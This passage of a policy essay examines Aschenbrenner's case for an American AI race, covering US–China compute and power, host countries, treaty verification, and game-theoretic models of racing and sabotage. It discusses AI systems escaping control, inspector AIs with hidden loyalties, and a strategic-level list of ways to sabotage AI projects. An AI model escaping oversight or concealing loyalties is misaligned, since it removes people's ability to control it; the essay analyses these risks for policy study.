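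Most allies have built very little, which weakens the plan. The European Union has less than 5% of the world's advanced AI computing. Its program for large public data centers received 76 expressions of interest in June 2025, but a year later nobody had started construction. By contrast, OpenAI's site in Abilene was running about 100,000 Nvidia chips within six months of its first delivery. Unless European governments change their rules, companies that want to build outside the United States will be able to do it faster in the Gulf than in much of Europe.

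### China's power and chips

Aschenbrenner's strongest reason for building quickly in the United States is that China can build power plants quickly. China generated about a third as much electricity as the United States in 2000 and nearly two and a half times as much in 2024. Its government can also push projects through over local objections and direct money to them.

China lacks chips. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), Epoch AI examined a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia that is one of the largest AI data centers in China. It has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, a gap of 1.15 OOMs, or a little over two years of growth at the pace in the series. Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones use more energy for the same work.

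Chinese labs can use many data centers, so a single site doesn't show the country's total computing capacity. But the United States also leads nationally. In 2025 it had about 75% of the world's advanced AI computing, while China had about 14%. China's AI chip production that year was probably only 1–4% of the American level, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues expected 1–2% in 2026. Part of China's 14% must therefore come from foreign chips.

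The United States has chips but struggles to find the power to run them, while China has spare power and too few chips. This changes the priorities in Aschenbrenner's argument. As long as it is true, controls on chip sales do more to preserve the American lead than building faster in Pennsylvania. Each chip sent abroad also becomes a security matter, because China has the electricity to run any that its companies can get. If Huawei catches up in chip manufacturing, China's surplus of power will become an advantage, and the United States will need the new power plants it is now slow to build.

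### Who counts as a democratic ally?

Aschenbrenner never defines "close democratic allies". Japan and most of western Europe clearly qualify, but other cases are harder. India is a democracy without a defense treaty with the United States. Turkey has a treaty through NATO, but its government has jailed leading opponents. South Korea holds elections and has a treaty, but its president tried to impose martial law in 2024.

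Aschenbrenner's three risks suggest criteria for choosing a host country, which would be more useful than a list of countries. The main advantage of a democracy is that others can stop its leader from taking a data center, as the US Supreme Court stopped President Truman from taking the steel mills. A suitable host would have independent courts, secure property rights and a security service that doesn't cooperate with China's. After the strikes on Amazon, it should also be hard for an enemy to hit. Canada easily meets these criteria, but the UAE doesn't because it lacks independent courts and is too close to Iran.

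In practice, American officials decide using different criteria. Under the July 2026 rule, when a company in the UAE applies to receive chips without a license, the secretary of commerce has 30 days to decide, after consulting the secretary of state and the national security adviser. The criteria are American security and foreign policy interests, and do not include democracy. The public had no chance to comment before the rule took effect. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) describes the rule as recognition of the UAE's role as a defense partner and its help in Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. The rule puts the UAE in the same export category as America's close allies, though only for approved buyers.

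In the rule, the government also promises to look favorably on chip exports involving MGX, an investment firm backed by the UAE government. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports that MGX had paid for a $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance with a digital currency issued by a company linked to Trump's family. Senator Elizabeth Warren attacked the decision and called for the commerce secretary to testify. Nobody has shown that the payment influenced the rule. But a president with this much discretion can reward a country for reasons unrelated to where AGI would be safe. If Congress wrote a list of approved host countries, it would at least have to defend its choices in a public debate.

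Allies also have reason to doubt that being a democracy earns them better treatment from the United States. The Commerce Department's June 2026 order on Anthropic's models applied to every foreign national, including British, Canadian and Japanese citizens. Four weeks later, the same department gave the UAE's armed forces access to advanced AI chips without a license.

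## The case for international cooperation instead of a national race

Aschenbrenner wants more from allies than land and power plants. He expects a coalition of democracies to build superintelligence together, and other countries, including China, to accept the coalition's terms once it has clearly won. He doesn't think rivals can agree on much before then. In Situational Awareness he calls an international safety treaty "fanciful", but several researchers have since written papers arguing the opposite.

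### Win first, then offer a deal

Aschenbrenner argues that any government that takes AI seriously enough to fear an accident will also realize that the country leading in AI could dominate the others. Each party to a treaty would therefore be tempted to break it by secretly or suddenly starting an intelligence explosion to reach superintelligence before the others could react, and would fear that the others were about to do the same. He adds that countries have struggled to keep climate treaties, which he considers a far easier problem.

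In a footnote, Aschenbrenner distinguishes stable arms control agreements from unstable ones. He considers the cuts the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated in the 1980s stable because each side kept thousands of nuclear weapons, so neither could overturn the balance with a crash program. He thinks complete disarmament would have been unstable because a side with a few dozen secret bombs would have had a monopoly. He also considers treaties unstable when they are made while technology is changing fast, as the limits on navies were after the First World War, and he puts AI in this group.

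The distinction is sound, but how unstable an AI treaty would be depends on when countries sign it. If everyone else had stopped, six months of secret work at the series' usual pace would put a cheater ahead by a factor of about 3 in effective compute. In an intelligence explosion of 5 OOMs a year, the factor would be about 320. Arms-control specialists call the time a cheater needs its *breakout time*. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran aimed to keep the country about a year away from having enough material for a bomb, instead of two or three months. A treaty can survive some cheating as long as

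breakout time > time to detect the cheating + time to respond

Aschenbrenner mainly describes the period around superintelligence, when breakout might take only weeks or months. His argument is much weaker against an agreement that stops development well before then.

*The Project*, a chapter of Situational Awareness, proposes two levels of international cooperation. The inner group would resemble the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Churchill and Roosevelt secretly agreed to pool their work on the atomic bomb, never to use the bomb against each other, and to use it against anyone else only if both consented. This group would include Britain for Google DeepMind, Japan and South Korea for their chip industries, and NATO members for their factories.

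The wider offer would go to everyone else, including dictatorships. It is modeled on Atoms for Peace, the American program of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology, and the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty. Countries that gave up their own superintelligence projects and accepted safety rules would share the peaceful benefits and receive a promise that the coalition would not attack them. China would get its offer once it had clearly lost the race. Aschenbrenner hopes for a lead of about two years at that point.

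### The nuclear precedents

Aschenbrenner calls negotiating from a lead the only path that anyone has shown to work. But the United States tried this in 1946, when it alone had the bomb, and failed. Under the Baruch Plan, an international authority would have controlled dangerous nuclear materials, and the Americans would have given up their bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted them to disarm first, rejected the plan, and tested its own bomb in 1949. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came two decades later, when five countries had nuclear weapons, and Washington and Moscow drafted it together. It limited the spread of the bomb, with American military protection persuading some allies to do without one, but it did not end the race between the United States and the Soviet Union.

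The other two models also have awkward histories. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, using heavy water from the United States. Congress knew nothing of the Quebec Agreement when it passed a law in 1946 that cut Britain off from American nuclear secrets, and Britain had to build its own bomb. An ally joining Aschenbrenner's coalition would want a public treaty approved by the Senate.

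Aschenbrenner could answer that the American lead in 1946 was too small, since the country had only a handful of bombs, and that superintelligence would leave China no choice but to accept. But a lead that large would make the promise of noninterference harder to believe, because nobody could hold the United States to it. The offer would also come when China had the most reason to attack American clusters. Aschenbrenner sees this danger and hopes a generous deal would prevent a last attempt at sabotage. China could more easily trust a deal offered earlier, while it still had some bargaining power.

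### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept the premises of the race but argue that these premises count against racing. They assume that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care above all about survival. They then describe three dangers that a country would have to overcome to win.

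The first danger is war. If an American superintelligence could cancel out China's nuclear deterrent, China would regard the project as a threat to its existence long before anyone finished it. It might launch a limited attack on data centers or chip factories, using hackers or conventional missiles, rather than accept permanent helplessness. The United States could avoid this risk only if China did not understand the importance of superintelligence, could not see how far the project had got, or expected to win the race itself. But if China didn't understand, there would be no race, and a project of that size would be almost impossible to hide. If China expected to win, the race would be too close for either side to spend time on safety. Better security would not remove the danger, because a China that couldn't keep up by stealing the work would have more reason to use force.

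Another danger is that a country could lose control of its own AI, since a system able to defeat every other army could also defeat its owner's. The system would give a decisive advantage only if its abilities grew too fast for rivals to react, and that speed would leave its developers very little time to test whether their controls still worked.

The last danger is that the United States could lose the democracy it meant to protect, even if it won the race. The few people in command of such a system would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies.

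Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a *trust dilemma*, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does but to race if the other races. In their example, each country gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. A country that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0. (The printed table matches this description only if each pair lists the second country's score first.) On these numbers, a government should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will.

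That result depends heavily on the assumed value of 10. Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which racing is rational. The United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own system, but a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't, an outcome it considers just as bad. Their argument is a strong reply to anyone who accepts the military premise and ignores the dangers, but it can't show that governments will trust each other.

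Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, so two countries could go to war, each expecting to win. They don't think China is yet determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, an American crash program could prompt China to start racing.

### Deterrence by sabotage

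Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang agree with Aschenbrenner that a voluntary halt wouldn't last. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), they point out that armies want the same abilities, such as hacking, that would trigger a halt. But they reject a Manhattan Project for AI. They argue that satellites could easily find its desert compound, many of its best researchers would have to be Chinese nationals, and China would not wait for it to succeed.

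Instead they expect a standoff they call mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction. A state that tries to dominate the others with AI must expect them to disable its project first. They could do this in increasingly aggressive ways:

1. Spies read the developers' messages and find out what the project is doing.
2. Hackers or bribed employees secretly spoil training runs, damage weights or make chips fail more often.
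3. Open cyberattacks shut down a data center's cooling or power.
4. Missiles or saboteurs destroy the data center or its power plant.
5. The attacker threatens things unrelated to AI.

Defending against these attacks would be very hard. Burying a giant data center could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and raise the cost to several hundred billion dollars. It would still not stop an insider. *Superintelligence Strategy* therefore recommends keeping the clusters vulnerable, as the superpowers did with their cities when they limited missile defenses in 1972. It also recommends that governments agree on what each kind of attack means, put big data centers far from cities, and allow inspections so that nobody bombs a site that only serves customers.

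MAIM conflicts with Aschenbrenner's second prescription, state-proof security, which is supposed to stop the bribed employees and hackers MAIM depends on. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that if AI projects became very resistant to sabotage, only the threat of missile attacks would remain, and that would be dangerously unstable.

Another weakness is that an intelligence explosion would be hard to detect. Seismometers can pick up a nuclear test from thousands of miles away, but a data center running automated researchers looks much like one serving customers. Rivals would need good spies or inspectors to tell the difference quickly. If they took two months to notice an intelligence explosion and decide what to do, the leader's effective compute could have grown sevenfold.

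It is also unclear what should trigger an attack. *Superintelligence Strategy* sets the threshold at fully autonomous AI research. The labs are moving gradually from research in which AI assists people to research that AI does alone, and METR estimates that AI assistance already accounts for most of the recent speedup in Anthropic's progress. There is no public evidence that China has sabotaged this work. China may not see a threat, may be unable to stop the work, or may be sabotaging it secretly.

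Rendall and colleagues doubt that governments would carry out the threat, because many officials still regard superintelligence as science fiction. They cite a RAND working paper, Burdette and Demelash's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, and find it hard to imagine the United States or China attacking a nuclear power over research that seems harmless. They think this could change if an intelligence explosion became obvious. Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centers showed that such buildings are easy to damage, but Iran was already at war and did not hit American soil.

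### A two-country example

A small example shows how much the right choice depends on what a government believes. Two equally strong countries can each race to build superintelligence, hold back, or hold back and sabotage the other if it races. If both hold back, each scores 0. If one wins and keeps its superintelligence under control, it scores 10 and the other scores −10. If the winner loses control, which happens with probability *p*, both score −90. When both race, each is equally likely to win.

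Against a rival that holds back, racing is worth

10(1 − *p*) − 90*p* = 10 − 100*p*

This is better than 0 only if *p* is below 10%. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay responding to Aschenbrenner's treaty argument, gives the same rule. If losing control is *d* times as bad as winning is good, holding back together is stable when *p* is above 1/(1 + *d*). The threshold is 50% if *d* is 1, 10% if *d* is 9, and 1% if *d* is 99.

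Against a rival that races, the scores are:

- racing: −90*p*
- holding back: −10 − 80*p*
- sabotage: −4 − 16*p*, if it works 80% of the time and the risk of retaliation costs 2 points

| Chance that the winner loses control | Best reply to a rival that holds back | Best reply to a rival that races |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | Race (8, against 0 for holding back) | Race (−1.8, against −4.3 for sabotage) |
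| 8% | Race (2, against 0 for holding back) | Sabotage (−5.3, against −7.2 for racing) |
| 20% | Hold back (0, against −10 for racing) | Sabotage (−7.2, against −18 for racing) |

Only a government that thinks superintelligence is quite safe should race regardless of what its rival does. The researchers at the leading labs who spoke to the Harrises typically put the chance of losing control at 10% to 80%, so a government that believed them would in most cases belong in the bottom row.

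Other beliefs change the answer too:

- **War.** If sabotage is likely to start a war and costs 20 points instead of 2, it beats racing only when *p* is above about 30%.
- **Success.** If sabotage works 40% of the time, it beats racing only when *p* is above 19%, instead of 5%.
- **The prize.** If winning and losing are worth 5 points instead of 10, holding back together is stable from a *p* of about 5%. Anyone who doubts that a lead in AI is decisive should therefore find a treaty more realistic.
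- **Trust.** With *p* at 20% and no sabotage, a country should hold back unless it thinks there is more than a 56% chance that its rival is secretly racing. With *p* at 12%, it can tolerate only a 19% chance.

Sabotage prevents a race only if it does more than delay the victim. At a *p* of 8%, racing against a rival whose sabotage works 80% of the time is still worth 0.4 points before counting the damage, because the sabotage fails one time in five. If each successful attack also does half a point of damage, racing gains nothing. If sabotage works only 40% of the time, the damage has to be 3 points, nearly a third of the prize, to have the same effect.

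The 90 points are as much a guess as Katzke and Futerman's 10. A leader's interests may also differ from the country's. One reader of the essay noted that an aging ruler might hope superintelligence would let him live almost forever, which would make winning worth far more to him.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, avoid choosing numbers. In their RAND model, being first is worth *A*, being second is worth *B*, and any accelerated effort costs both countries *c* in expected harm. A careful country facing one that accelerates is first with probability *x*. Both countries are stuck in a race if

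(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

Otherwise mutual caution is also stable, as long as each country trusts the other to be careful. In a version with repeated decisions, caution is easier to sustain if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round, because the steady income from ordinary AI then matters more. Short timelines therefore make cooperation harder even for governments that agree about the danger, which partly supports Aschenbrenner's position.

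Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, find a case with unequal countries in which the leader should pause but the follower should race, because the leader's pause is the follower's only chance to overtake. This is an important objection to an American pause without a Chinese one. They are more optimistic about a joint pause. With equal countries, a 15% risk from racing and little technical uncertainty, their formulas make pausing the best reply to a pause once losing control is 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Above 8.9 times, a country should pause even if its rival races. However, a country that pauses in their model can still reach superintelligence first, only more slowly and without risk. This is closer to careful development than to a halt, so the figures, especially the second, are weak evidence about a real moratorium. Two of the seven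 authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a moratorium.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) reports the least hopeful result. In its basic model, the United States and China would grow fastest by cooperating, but each country's best strategy is to sabotage the other. Powerful new weapons and the option of a first strike make matters worse. Cooperation becomes possible only when the model includes growing dangers to both countries, such as misuse or loss of control.

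### A verified halt or a joint project

The most ambitious treaty proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China limit the size of training runs and ban research that leads toward superintelligence. People could keep using today's safe AI. Without the research ban, better algorithms would let a cheater do more with fewer chips. Scher and colleagues admit that governments lack the political will for such an agreement.

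MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) argues that enemies have often joined forces against something worse. Britain and the United States fought beside the Soviet Union in the Second World War, and China's Nationalists and Communists suspended their civil war to fight Japan. The essay concedes that superintelligence is a less obvious enemy, but it understates the difference. Stalin had a pact with Hitler until Germany invaded the Soviet Union, and the United States entered the war only after Pearl Harbor. These alliances suggest that rivals cooperate once they have been attacked, which might be too late for MIRI's purposes.

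A limit on AI would be less drastic than a halt. Governments could, for example, cap the largest training runs or forbid AI systems to do research without human supervision. A limit would sacrifice fewer of AI's benefits, but inspectors would have to tell permitted from forbidden work on the same machines.

A joint project would instead have the rivals build superintelligence together. Supporters often compare it to CERN, the European physics laboratory. One 2023 proposal, the Multinational AGI Consortium, would give a single international organization the exclusive right to develop the most advanced AI. If it worked, nobody would have a reason to race. But it would need as much verification as a halt, because members would still have to check that nobody was running a secret project. They would also have to share methods and weights, and agree on who gives the system its orders. The country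 hosting the data center could seize it. ITER, a fusion reactor that the United States, China, Russia, the European Union and others agreed to build in 2006, shows that rivals can share expensive technology, but it is many years late. Slowness would help safety, as long as every member kept its promise not to go faster alone.

Some strategists would prepare for the dangers of AI without trying to win or stop the race. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience in place of threats to attack data centers. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop defenses against AI-enabled weapons. The United States could take these steps without other countries' agreement, and they would be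 useful whether or not a treaty followed. But they would do little about a superintelligence that escaped its makers' control.

### What inspectors could check in 2026

| What a treaty needs to check | Possible methods | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Where the largest data centers are | Satellite images, power supply, construction records | Works well for the biggest sites |
| Whether declared chips are still there | Visits, serial numbers, tamper-evident cameras | Feasible, but no treaty requires it |
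| Where new chips go | Sales licenses, resale records, spot checks | Partial; smugglers have got chips into China |
| What the chips are computing | Records kept by the chips, inspection software | Unproven at large scale |
| Whether anyone is secretly improving algorithms | Whistleblowers, interviews, espionage | Weak |

Buildings are the easy part. Epoch AI could estimate the capacity of Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia from outside, and a government has better satellites. A small cluster would be harder to find. One with 10,000 H100s needs about 10 MW, a hundredth of the power of a one-gigawatt cluster. If a dangerous training run needed the whole gigawatt, the hidden cluster would have to train for much longer or find methods 100 times as efficient. The time it would need to find them is

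log₁₀(100) ÷ (OOMs of algorithmic progress a year)

Two OOMs of progress would take four years at the series' pace of 0.5 OOM a year, or two years at Epoch AI's best guess of 1 OOM a year. Inspectors would therefore probably have time to find a hidden cluster, even without perfect information. At 5 OOMs a year, the same progress would take only about five months, but Aschenbrenner derives that pace from tens of millions of chips, and a hidden cluster would have far fewer. These margins shrink if published research keeps improving algorithms, which is the strongest argument for including research in a halt.

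The hardest task is telling what a known data center is doing. Katzke and Futerman expected a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and separate from the rest of the economy. This looks doubtful in 2026, because the labs use the same kinds of cluster to serve customers, train models and automate their own research. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that trusted AI systems could inspect code inside a facility and report only whether it broke the rules, but calls the idea speculative. Both governments would first have to trust that the AI had no hidden loyalties. Switching chips off altogether would be much easier to check, because idle chips use little power, but more than a billion people now use AI and could lose access to it.

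Inspection also conflicts with secrecy. Katzke and Futerman cite research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because inspections that reveal enough to prove compliance often also reveal military secrets. To prove compliance, a lab built to keep out Chinese spies would have to admit Chinese inspectors. Engineers could reduce the problem by deciding which parts of a site outsiders may examine, which is much easier before construction than afterward.

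The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which Abraham and colleagues mention as an example of rivals restraining themselves, had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons program after signing it. Nuclear inspectors did better, though they missed Iraq's secret bomb program before the 1991 Gulf War because they visited mainly the sites Iraq had declared. An AI treaty would need the right to inspect undeclared sites as well as declared ones.

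### Where governments stand

The US government is the most openly opposed to binding rules. President Trump has said that whoever wins in AI wins overall. In September 2025 his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the United Nations that the United States rejected centralized global governance of AI.

China says it wants international governance of AI. President Xi Jinping launched a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, and in July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, for which China offered Shanghai as the headquarters. These proposals emphasize access for developing countries, common standards and a larger role for the UN, but neither would halt work on superintelligence. Xi has mentioned the risk of losing control of AI. But Roussel and colleagues note that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced a plan, backed by more than $53 billion,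 to reach superintelligence. The proposals give other governments something to negotiate over, but they don't show that China would accept inspectors in its data centers.

On November 9, 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signers promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Shared alerts could still be useful, since governments that learn about accidents from each other may come to agree about the danger. But the agreement does nothing to prevent breakout, because it doesn't restrict development and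 neither of the two main rivals has joined it.

Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). His deadline would fall in November 2027, the month by which Aschenbrenner now expects Claude to do 95% of Anthropic's research. Guterres's term ends on December 31, 2026, so his successor will have to persuade Washington and Beijing.

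The United States and China have reached one small agreement on AI. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement includes no inspections and requires neither side to give up anything it wants. A similarly modest next step would be a hotline for warning each other about an AI system that had escaped control. This would let each government show that it took the danger seriously without opening its data centers to inspectors.
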